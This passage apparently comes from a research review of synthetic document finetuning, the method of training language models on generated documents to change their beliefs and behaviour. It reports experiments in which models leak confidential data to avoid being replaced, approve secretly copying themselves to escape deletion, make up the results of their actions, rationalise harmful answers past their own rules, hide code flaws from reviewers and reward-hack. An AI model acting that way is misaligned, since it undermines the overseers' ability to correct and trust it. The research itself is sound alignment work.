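Reversed text and identity sentences also change only the data, but they are harder to recommend for this purpose. Reversed text works well for recalling names and short descriptions, but no one seems to have tested it on rules. The identity bridge already works poorly with a name of three tokens, and a situation such as "a task that involves deleting a file someone else created" is much longer.

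## What goes into a document corpus meant to change behavior?

Varied text for every rule, with the situation before the action, is more than people can easily write by hand. The usual solution is synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of documents that all treat some claim as true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) presented a recipe that several later teams adapted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believe what they learn this way.

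Both teams mostly taught models false facts, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. False facts make the effect easy to see, because a model that recommends 450°F almost certainly got the number from the documents. But these facts are about the world, not about how an AI behaves.

### From one description to thousands of documents

The recipe starts from a universe context, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For Pangolin, this could be several paragraphs on Latent AI, its reasons for choosing German and the people who use the chatbot. A language model does most of the remaining work:

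1. **Key facts.** It breaks the universe context into separate facts, for example that Pangolin answers in German whatever language the user writes in.
2. **Document types.** For each fact, it lists kinds of documents that might mention the fact online, such as news reports or support tickets.
3. **Document ideas.** It turns each type into specific plans, for example a support ticket from a hotel manager in Leeds whose guests cannot read the replies.
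4. **Documents.** It writes one or more documents from each plan.
5. **Revision.** It criticizes each document and rewrites it, removing contradictions and leftovers such as "[Name here]".

The developer then trains the target model on the documents as in pretraining, often with ordinary text mixed in.

The corpus grows quickly because the stages multiply. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, wrote a universe context about a fictional series of models that add a special symbol to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They extracted 11 key facts from it. For each fact, they generated 75 document types, with 40 ideas for each type:

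75 × 40 = 3,000 ideas per fact

11 × 3,000 = 33,000 ideas in total.

With 1 to 10 documents per idea, a single fact could have up to 30,000 documents and the whole corpus up to 330,000. The final corpus had 164,470 documents, or about five per idea. It contained about 90 million tokens, roughly 550 per document.

Such a corpus is cheap to produce. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents on one fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and about $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

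### More than rewording

A thousand rewordings of "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" contain the same single piece of information. The document pipeline also varies the genre, the author, the context and the consequences of the fact. For Pangolin, it might produce documents like these:

| Document | Author | What it adds to the bare fact |
|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | A hotel manager in Leeds | Guests who ask in English cannot read the replies |
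| Job advertisement | Latent AI | The company needs testers who read German |
| Blog post | A language teacher in Lyon | Students use the chatbot for reading practice |
| Market report | A financial analyst | The chatbot sells well in Austria and poorly in Spain |

All four documents can describe Pangolin without quoting its replies. Each connects the chatbot's German to another subject the model has learned about, such as hotels or hiring. The support ticket also gives the situation, a question in English, before the response, which is the order they occur in when the model is used.

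Slocum and colleagues tested whether this extra variety matters by changing the number of different prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the corpus at 40,000 documents. At the low end, the corpus consisted only of paraphrases of the universe context. More diversity made little difference when they asked the model directly about the fact, but it greatly improved scores on tests of whether the model used the fact elsewhere.

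Their tests of such use include writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A model that has only learned to answer "450°F" when asked for the temperature will not account for that heat in the budget.

This result helps explain an earlier one that seems to contradict it. Wang and colleagues trained one model on a million tokens of rephrased universe contexts and another on a million tokens of documents, and the two did about equally well. But they tested the models with a direct question, asking which of two descriptions, one true and one false, was more likely. Diversity made little difference to direct questions in the later experiments too. Rewording may therefore be enough to make a model agree with a claim, while a wider range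 of documents helps it use the claim.

The kind of variety also matters when the corpus is very large. According to *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), adding more synthetic documents brings diminishing gains, probably because the documents become too similar. Some rewriting methods vary the style but repeat the same topics. Another varies the topics by focusing on different entities in the source, but its documents are all similar in style. The paper proposes giving the writing model a specific question each time and asking for a document that would help answer it. This varied both style and content, and each doubling of the number of synthetic tokens then raised accuracy by about the same amount.

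A language model tends to repeat the same details even when it generates documents from many different plans. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Apollo Research reports 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data. It began using prompts that list things to avoid, and it had some success with adding randomly generated names.

### How many documents?

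Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to favor the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Adding more documents helped most with the least believable facts and the harder tests. Wang and colleagues also found that belief grew stronger with more documents in every model they tried.

A developer can replace some of those documents with repetition. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues held the amount of training constant and reduced the number of different documents, so that a model might see 2,000 documents 20 times each instead of 40,000 once. The training was no less effective for the more plausible facts, but for one implausible fact, the share of answers consistent with it fell from 80% to 50%.

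Apollo Research compared one, three, five and seven passes with a fixed total of about 20.5 million tokens, so more passes meant fewer different documents. Three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behavior in several experiments. Repetition is apparently much less of a problem here than in the chatbot experiments with GPT-3, where each chatbot had a single sentence. Two thousand different documents about a fact already vary a lot.

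Recent practice is in the same range. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) follows the recipe with 10,000 documents per fact and a single training pass.

### Clear statements that agree with each other

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes a good document by starting with a deliberately poor set that was vague, contradicted the universe context in places and contained obvious signs of machine writing. Claude then revised the documents with a different aim each time. Belief increased substantially when the revisions made the documents more consistent with the universe context or made them state the fact more clearly and directly, but making them more realistic had much less effect.

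An error in the earlier study supports this. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief. Two months later, they found they had not given the universe context to the model that wrote the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. Most of its original benefit had apparently come from correcting those contradictions.

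A document's apparent authority had little effect on whether models believed it. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous or invented ones, or removed them, belief stayed the same. In the experiment with TechNews and BusinessNews, by contrast, GPT-3 learned to favor the outlet whose claims other training text had confirmed. A source's name may affect what a model learns only if other training text has shown the source to be reliable.

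Text can also be too direct. Plain explanatory text about a fact, with no fictional document around it, worked less well than the same number of tokens of documents. Conversations between a user and an assistant worked about as well as documents, but only when the model trained on both sides.

Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. The model did not adopt the false belief when it was trained on conversations with an instruction to pretend the claim was true and then tested without that instruction. The researchers suggest that it learned to play a role and that its ordinary answers stayed the same.

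### Claims the model can believe

Both teams found that success depends heavily on how plausible the claim is to the model beforehand. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false facts into four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
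| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The trained models used facts from the first three groups in most of the practical tasks and usually defended them against another model's arguments. They were less reliable with obvious errors. The probability the original model gave the false answer in a multiple-choice question explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. A developer can therefore roughly estimate how hard a claim will be to teach before generating any documents.

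A model can use an implausible claim from its training documents without agreeing that it is true. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the false law to solve a physics problem, but recognized the true one when given descriptions of both.

They also taught a model that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When prompted to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, the model sometimes added such a comment, although it almost always rejected the claim about reviewers when asked to compare it with the truth. Models more often fail in the opposite way, by recalling a claim without acting on it. The result is only weak evidence of the documents' power to change behavior, however, because stating the claim in the prompt also led the model to add the comments.

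A description of an AI's conduct is probably more plausible to a model when the conduct fits what the model has already learned about AIs. If so, documents about an assistant that asks before deleting files should need less repetition than documents about one that answers every question in German, but neither team tested this.

### Making a fact available without making it intrusive

Training on documents about a single subject can make a model bring up that subject where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false account of how the ALS drug Relyvrio won approval. The model then mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The word "vermilion" spread in a similar way in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

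Two changes reduced the problem. The first was to add as many ordinary web pages to the training set as there were synthetic documents. Baines and colleagues also mixed their documents one to one with ordinary text. The second was to put a short tag before each synthetic document and leave the tag out of the training loss. The model then learns to write about the subject after the tag and does so less often elsewhere. Neither change weakened the model's belief in the fact much.

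A developer who wants to change behavior may have the opposite problem. Apollo Research found that models could answer questions about the documents well and still reason and act in its tests as if they had never seen them. Its researchers therefore dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages.

They also wrote documents closer to the situations in the tests. Suppose a test asks a model to reorganize software written in TypeScript. A document stating that European regulators prefer defensive programming may have no effect, while one about what those regulators require when someone reorganizes TypeScript services is more directly connected to the task. In some experiments, this considerably improved recall during the task.

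Placing the actual test prompts at the start of the training documents was the most effective method, but it was unreliable. Some models started to write like web pages and became much worse assistants. Even without this method, between 2% and 10% of replies from the model gpt-oss-120b could end in gibberish. These results come from working notes that give few figures for the comparisons.

Matching documents to the test also defeats part of the purpose, because a model that follows a rule only in the settings its documents mention needs new documents for each new setting.

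### Teaching traits to Gemini

In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind used the method to teach behavior instead of facts. The team wrote a short list of desirable traits for Gemini 3 Flash and generated forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about a world in which Gemini has those traits. It trained the model first on these documents, much as Li and colleagues had done with documents about a model specification, and then on conversations that demonstrated the traits.

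To test recall, the researchers asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a trait on the list. To test behavior, they used four kinds of situations unlike the training conversations. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model, posing as a client, tried to get it to confirm a delusion.

The early versions trained on documents recalled the traits better but did not reliably show them in conversation. In the final results, training on conversations improved behavior on all of the tests, and training on documents improved it on most of them, often adding to the improvement from the conversations.

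Some failures came from patterns that no single example revealed. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it generated conversations in which a user made an unclear request and the model asked a question. Each conversation was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the user wanted to know what 1 + 1 is.

The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on too many examples of the form "if X then Y" can learn "always do Y". A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a share q of the examples contain situations that call for a question, and the model in the example asks one. In the remaining examples, no question is necessary and the model just answers. A model that ignores the situation and gives asking the same probability p every time has an average loss of

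L = − q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

If q is 1, the loss approaches zero as p approaches 1, so training does not push the model to take the situation into account. If q is 0.9, a model that ignores the situation can reach a loss no lower than about 0.33, using natural logarithms, while a model that distinguishes the two situations can still bring it close to zero. Including clear requests that need no question therefore lets training correct the habit. For the rule about files, this means also describing an agent that deletes its own temporary files without asking.

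A repeated plot caused a different problem. In many of the generated documents, a character criticized Gemini for some action, then suddenly realized the action had been right. The researchers think this gave the model a muddled signal, since each story also contains a case against the behavior. They told the writing model to avoid both this plot and text that reads like corporate publicity.

To find such patterns, they had a language model read batches of the data and list what recurred, then counted how often each pattern appeared in a larger sample. In one case, they suspected that conversations opening with emotional support were making Gemini more willing to confirm delusions, so they retrained the model without those conversations. The share of replies with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the model did about as well as before on the delusion test. The conversations had therefore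 affected how Gemini opened its replies, but apparently not its willingness to confirm delusions.

The team has less evidence for its other advice. It recommends deciding, before writing each document, which trait to show, what Gemini does because of it, and how the text will explain the connection. It also recommends rewriting documents from scratch after criticism. Finally, it suspects that the original list of traits should include guidance on how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them. This would supply some of the missing contrast in "if X then Y".

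Google DeepMind's researchers did not test most of these recommendations separately. They are the main differences between the document sets that worked and those that did not, so any one of them might be unnecessary. The team spent many weeks without a positive result from documents, and its models often lost general abilities along the way. The researchers suspect that starting from a pretrained model, before any training as an assistant, helped solve this.

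### A belief with narrow effects

In another experiment from 2026, a model passed tests of belief but still behaved much as before. A researcher taught the open model Qwen3-32B that in 2027 a respected research consortium will find that the most advanced AI systems are moral persons, whose interests count in their own right. The training consisted of three passes over 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, with no ordinary text mixed in.

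Training easily instilled the belief. The model did well on tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including indirect questions and a debate with an opponent. Describing the consortium's findings in the prompt of an untrained copy also worked well.

The researcher then asked 50 questions about an AI that steals from its user and claims the money as payment for degrading work. The trained model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, compared with almost none for the original model. The copy with the description in its prompt sided with the AI much more often.

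Longer conversations gave mixed results. In seven scenarios, another model questioned the trained model or gave it tasks, usually in five separate runs. The trained model changed a great deal in conversations about AI welfare. It called itself a moral person, although the consortium's finding covered only certain systems from 2027. In one run, it approved of secretly copying itself to another server to avoid deletion.

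In five workplace scenarios, the trained model behaved almost exactly like the original model, even though these scenarios also involved conflicts between the interests of humans and AIs. In one, the model was asked to delete an AI that had said it wanted to continue existing. The seventh scenario was hard to interpret because the trained model had begun to make up the results of its actions.

With so few runs, small changes in the workplace scenarios could have gone unnoticed. The researcher suggests that the model needs a cue from the documents, such as the year 2027 or the term "long-horizon" for the systems concerned. The belief tests often contained that term, which may have made the belief look more general than it was. If this is right, documents that connect the finding with ordinary office work without using either cue should change the workplace behavior more.

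## Are descriptions enough without examples of the behavior?

When documents change what a model believes but not how it acts, demonstrations may change its behavior. Li and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents first makes the same demonstrations much more effective. Baines and colleagues (2026) found that a small change in the demonstrations can cancel most of this benefit.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

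Demonstrations show what a model should do but often not why. Suppose the assistant in the training conversations prefers cream cheese to Brie. It might favor things that are cheap and easy to find, or things associated with American culture, or it might just like the taste of cream cheese more. A model that learns only from these conversations could generalize in any of these ways.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences but different reasons for them, affordability in one and American culture in the other. They generated documents about each specification and trained a copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The affordability copy tended to choose more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the American culture copy took more pro-American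 positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

The conversations also contributed to this effect, even though they were only about cheese. When the researchers trained further copies on the documents and on general assistant data that did not cover cheese, those copies showed the intended values less strongly than the copies trained on both the documents and the conversations.

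Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and asked whether the two kinds of training do more together than their separate effects would add up to. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the extra effect is

E = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Testing six models on two values gave twelve results. Six were clearly above zero, one was marginally so, and five could have been zero. Llama showed an extra effect for the pro-American value (0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04), while Mistral's Nemo showed the opposite (0.01 and 0.20). In three models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them.

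These results come from single runs, whereas the original finding came from four, and some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, so they do not refute that finding. But they suggest that how well documents and demonstrations combine depends heavily on the model.

### An agent that learns of its replacement

The other main experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to what worries developers. A model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential information.

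For this experiment, the researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can undermine good judgment. The demonstrations were conversations with one question and one answer each. None of them showed an agent handling email, so the model had to carry what it learned into a very different setting. The table gives the share of tests in which the model took a harmful action:

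| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues write that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to matching the two combined. That is clearly true of Qwen2.5, but the demonstrations accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li's team had released, they measured 48% for Qwen2.5 without the documents and 3% with them, but only 14% and 11% for Qwen3.

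Documents also appear to help most when a developer has few demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result, and Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the demonstrations included reasoning. At the high end of the range, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. The test can't distinguish between models that all score near zero, so a harder one might still reveal a difference.

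### Do the reasons matter?

If documents work by supplying a reason for the demonstrated behavior, a specification that explains its rules should work better than one that only lists them. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split them into many detailed subrules. The last two were equally long, and the amount of training was the same for all three.

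Both additions reduced harmful actions. The researchers also looked for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Specifications with reasons did better than specifications with extra detail, although the difference on Qwen3 is small. Each specification shaped both the documents and the demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reasons mattered in the documents, the demonstrations, or both.

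Work at Anthropic suggests that showing a model the right action is not enough, and that the reasons given for the action matter too. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up a chance to reach its goal unethically. This reduced misconduct in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated replies in which the assistant's actions were still acceptable but it discussed the ethics of the choice more often. The best version of this training reduced misconduct to about 3%.

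A later study found no such advantage. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said the rules apply because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favor America. For example, the third said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The training included documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning that rewarded following the constitution.

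The models learned the reasons and could cite them, but the three versions behaved much alike in tests of honesty and misconduct. This may be because the third constitution gives a poor reason, since national interest is a less direct reason to avoid harm than the harm itself. Li and colleagues, by contrast, explained each rule at length. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution. Still, their result shows that giving a reason for a rule does not reliably make a model follow it better.

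### Dispatching trading ships

Baines and colleagues invented a task so that a model could have learned little about it in pretraining. An AI clerk must assign a trading voyage to one of several crews. It can follow either of two motives, which they call Charter and Coin.

Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if its skill is at least equal to the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The clerk chooses the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. If crews are tied, the clerk compares the days since their last voyage, then how often they have deferred that quarter, and finally their rank in a register. The clerk does not consider price. Under Coin, the clerk chooses the crew with the lowest total price, which leaves the most profit because the payment for the voyage is fixed.

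The two motives can lead to the same choice. In one training example, the voyage has a difficulty of 4, lasts five days and needs three sailors. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and is the only one to qualify. It charges 40 coins to set out, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty:

40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405 coins.

The next cheapest crew costs 510, so Kest is also the most profitable choice. The example shows the clerk choosing Kest and gives no reason.

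The researchers midtrained copies of the open model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about Charter clerks, documents about Coin clerks, or unrelated text, using 190 million tokens each time. All the copies then got general assistant training, followed by 8,192 examples of the task. The test used voyages on which the motives disagree, where the Charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest on average. The table gives the share of answers that chose the Charter's crew:

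| Task examples in training | Charter documents | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 16% |
| 8,192 in which the motives agree | 90% | 37% |
| The same, but with 164 replaced by Coin choices | 13% | 5% |
| The same, but with 164 replaced by Charter choices | 92% | 77% |
| 8,192 Charter choices where the motives disagree | 98% | 98% |

The second row supports Li and colleagues' main idea. The examples were ambiguous, and the documents determined how the model interpreted them. After the same examples, the copy trained on Coin documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The first row shows that the documents had little effect without task examples, although about a quarter of the Charter model's answers at that stage were unreadable.

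The outcome reversed when 164 examples, or 2%, were replaced with ones in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the one the Charter required. The documents then made only a small difference, 13% compared with 5%, and extending the midtraining to a billion tokens raised the 13% only to 17%. The change also worked in the other direction, though less completely. After 164 Charter examples, the model with Coin documents made the Coin choice 46% of the time, down from 92%.

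The documents look even less valuable in the fourth row, where 164 clear examples raised Charter choices from 37% to 77% without any Charter documents. In the smaller Gemma 3 12B, 164 clear examples and 50 million tokens of midtraining each raised the share from 22% to 65%.

A simple calculation shows how so few examples can matter so much. Suppose that the documents leave a learner with odds O₀ that the clerk follows the Charter and not Coin. After n examples, an ideal reasoner's odds would be

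Oₙ = O₀ × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each r is the probability of the choice in that example if the clerk follows the Charter, divided by its probability if the clerk seeks profit. When both motives lead to the same crew, r is 1, so the 8,028 ambiguous examples leave the odds as they were. Now suppose that a Charter clerk picks the cheaper crew by mistake once in 20 times, and a Coin clerk picks it 19 times in 20. Each contrary example then divides the odds by 19, and five of them outweigh initial odds of a million to one.

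The 164 examples are the only ones that bear on the choice between the motives, so they make up 100% of the relevant evidence, not 2%. Although training a neural network is not ideal reasoning, switching to profit is a sensible response to that evidence, and the result does not show that the documents had only a weak effect.

Another of the paper's experiments is harder to explain this way. In it, 10% of the examples favored the Charter, 10% favored Coin and the rest were ambiguous. The opposing examples should have canceled each other out, yet the documents lost most of their effect. Real training data may be closer to this mixture, since its mistakes need not all favor the same side.

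The reversal did not show in conversation. Baines and colleagues compared the model whose training examples were all ambiguous with the one trained on the 164 contrary examples. The two models' knowledge of the Charter's clauses was about equal, and they claimed about equally often to put rules before profit. The difference appeared when they had to choose a crew, and it grew as the Charter's crew became more expensive. The first model kept choosing that crew, but the second did so much less often.

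### Rules that no example used

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach behavior that no example covers. They used examples in which two of the Charter's seven clauses, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, never decided the choice, though the documents covered both. This time, every example followed the Charter at the expense of profit.

The models learned the other five clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. On voyages where the correct choice depended on one of the missing clauses, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. GLM's gain is substantial, but it still applied the missing clauses only about half the time, which is too seldom to count as following them.

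The examples may have taught the models to skip these clauses. The register decides a case only when the crews are tied on deferrals, so a model that goes straight from the days since the last voyage to the register gets every example the register decides right, and training doesn't correct it.

About half of the documents worked through a case, so even these gains did not come from description alone. One memo compares four crews with identical records and explains that the voyage belongs to Pearltide, which has the most deferrals. The researchers replaced such documents about the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description. They report that the gain was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean that it fell by that fraction or to that fraction. About 9 of GLM's 34 points and 7 of Gemma's 11 remained under the first reading, and about 25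 and 4 under the second.

An experiment with Gemma 3 12B gives a clearer figure. The researchers removed the worked cases for all seven clauses, then trained the model on the ambiguous examples. The model made charter choices 22% of the time with unrelated text, 65% with the usual documents and 37% with descriptions only, so about a third of the benefit remained.

Before the model saw any task examples, the result was 38% with both sets of documents. The worked cases seem to have helped it connect the later examples with the Charter, much as Oryx's French replies helped a model use its descriptions of other chatbots. However, each set was run only once, and the documents meant to be purely descriptive contained some examples. The instructions for writing them allowed short illustrations, and one memo gives one named crew precedence over another because the first has three deferrals and the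 second has one.

Examples can even weaken behavior that a model has learned from documents. Baines and colleagues invented a version of the programming language Python, called Python 4, with eight unusual rules. Every line ends in two semicolons, for example, and the word "and" becomes "AND". All eight rules were in the documents, many of which contained code, but only four were in the later examples. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air used the rules in tests designed to require them:

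| Training examples | Four rules in the examples | Four rules only in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 75% |
| 256 | 90% | 68% |
| 1,024 | 91% | 50% |

After researchers trained Gemma 4 12B on a thousand solutions selected to leave out certain Python 4 rules, its use of those rules fell from 48% to 9%. The model may have learned from these solutions that programmers don't use those rules, although no solution broke one. A company that trains a model on a narrow set of demonstrations could therefore make it less likely to follow the rest of its specification.

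### What reinforcement learning finds and keeps

All the examples so far specified exactly what the model should write. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a good reply before training can reward it, and a description can affect which replies the model tries. Berglund and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Pangolin, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1.

They first finetuned one copy on the reworded descriptions and auxiliary demonstrations, and a control model on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, a difference of less than 10%. Then both models wrote film reviews as Pangolin, in response to an English prompt that did not mention German. The reward for a review y was

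R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y),

where the first term ranges from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and german(y) is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. The best strategy was therefore to write in German, but nothing in the task hinted at it.

The control model learned to write more and more positive reviews in English and leveled off at a reward of about 0.95. The model with the descriptions was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. These are averages over 50 runs.

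The description only had to make German likely enough for the model to produce it occasionally during training. If a model writes in German with probability p, the first German review comes after 1/p attempts on average. Training therefore soon has a German review to reward if p is one in a hundred, but effectively never does if p is one in ten million. Once training had rewarded German enough, the description no longer governed the behavior, and the model tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names too.

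In the shipping task, by contrast, reinforcement learning made the documents matter less. Baines and colleagues rewarded a version of Gemma 4 for correct choices on the ambiguous voyages. When the model answered without written reasoning, the Charter documents increased Charter choices by only 8 points over the control, compared with 34 points after ordinary finetuning (the full results in their appendix imply about 20 rather than 34). When the model reasoned first, the documents gave it a moderate advantage that shrank slightly during training. The model could still state the Charter's principles when asked.

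The rewards explain much of the contrast. Writing in German earned ten times as much reward as the best English review, so training would strengthen the behavior described. On the ambiguous voyages, following the Charter earned no more than looking for the lowest price, so training did not favor the Charter. Comparing prices may also be easier to learn than working through seven clauses.

Larger experiments also suggest that whether the effect of documents lasts depends on later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude base model on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then only on general conversations. This reduced blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. The stories show AIs making good decisions and describe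 their thinking, so they are a kind of demonstration. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

OpenAI also trained models on 230,000 stories and articles about what AIs chose to do, but followed this with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming and no safety training. In tests of agents, models trained on stories about good AIs, stories about bad AIs or no such stories had about the same average score, so narrated examples were evidently not enough here. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so the later training may not be the only reason for their different results.

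Rewards that directly oppose the documents are a more severe test. Khursheed and colleagues taught their models the constitution through documents, demonstrations and rewards, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal.

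What the models learned from the constitution still affected their reasoning, but they used it to justify the rewarded behavior. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

Documents that try to change the meaning of a bad behavior, instead of preventing it, have also had little success. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The documents were meant to stop Llama 3.3 70B from becoming misaligned more broadly once it learned to hack, but the model became misaligned anyway.

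### Do the two papers conflict?

Li and colleagues and Baines and colleagues both found that documents had a limited effect on their own and a much larger one when the later examples fit the documents. They disagree about how well the combination withstands examples that do not fit the documents.

Baines and colleagues tested this by repeating the email experiment with contrary examples, in which the assistant acts against the specification. Without contrary examples, the Qwen2.5 model trained on documents and demonstrations took harmful actions in 6% of tests. When 2% of the examples were contrary, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not seen the documents. When 20% were contrary, the rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contrary.

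So the documents gave far more protection here than in the shipping task, but they didn't protect completely. Li and colleagues had reported greater robustness, but in that comparison their Qwen2.5 model already acted harmfully about half the time with no contrary examples, which left little room for it to get worse. Their main result for the same training was 5%. The retest started from a rate close to that 5% and found a steeper rise.

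The remaining 98% of the examples also differ between the two tasks. In the email experiment, they demonstrate the behavior that the specification calls for, so the contrary examples are a small minority of the evidence. In the shipping task, they don't indicate which motive to follow. The email experiment also concerns familiar ethical questions, while the Charter is an arbitrary procedure that the model knows only from the documents. Either difference could make the email result more robust. No one appears to have separated them, but one way would be to run the email experiment with examples that fit both good and bad motives.

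Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from different conditions. The shipping task resembles the situation of a company whose demonstrations leave an important choice open. Suppose that in nearly all of them, the agent deletes only its own files. These demonstrations are consistent with the rule about asking before deleting a colleague's file, but also with deleting whatever is in the way. If the few remaining demonstrations show the agent clearing out a shared folder without asking, they could outweigh a large collection of documents about the rule. Finding and correcting those few, or adding a few hundred demonstrations in which the agent comes across someone else's file and asks, would probably help more than generating more documents.

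## Do larger models need less help from the data?

Larger models seem to reduce the work of choosing documents and demonstrations carefully, but not to remove it. In the chatbot study, larger models acted on descriptions more often, and later experiments suggest that they learn from fewer documents. But they also gain more from varied text than small models do, and when training states a fact in only one direction, size has not helped models recall it in the other.

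### Which chatbot tasks improved with size

Berglund and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-3 and two of LLaMA-1 on the same reworded descriptions and auxiliary demonstrations. The table gives each model's average accuracy over all seven chatbots and its accuracy on three of the tasks. The LLaMA-1 averages are calculated from the scores on the individual tasks.

| Model | Parameters | All seven | Fixed phrase (Quokka) | Antonym (Raccoon) | Calling code (Aardvark) |
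|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 billion | 22% | 76% | 51% | 0% |
| LLaMA-1 | 13 billion | 23% | 98% | 31% | 0% |

GPT-3's average rose with each increase in model size, with all five prompt formats. But the smallest model's 10% comes almost entirely from Quokka's fixed phrase. Without Quokka, the four GPT-3 models average about 2%, 2%, 18% and 25%, from smallest to largest. The two smallest therefore did little more than repeat training text. Most of the improvement came at 6.7 billion parameters, when GPT-3 began to give antonyms and calling codes. No GPT-3 model answered in German as Pangolin with this prompt.

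The evidence from LLaMA-1 is weaker. Berglund and colleagues report that accuracy improved with size in both families, but the two LLaMA-1 averages differ by only about one point. The larger model was better at Quokka's phrase and at labeling sentiment, but worse at antonyms and German. Without Quokka, its average is 11%, compared with 13% for the smaller model. In the two-hop test, where the prompt doesn't name the chatbot, LLaMA-1 with 13 billion parameters had the best score, 9%, ahead of the much larger GPT-3.

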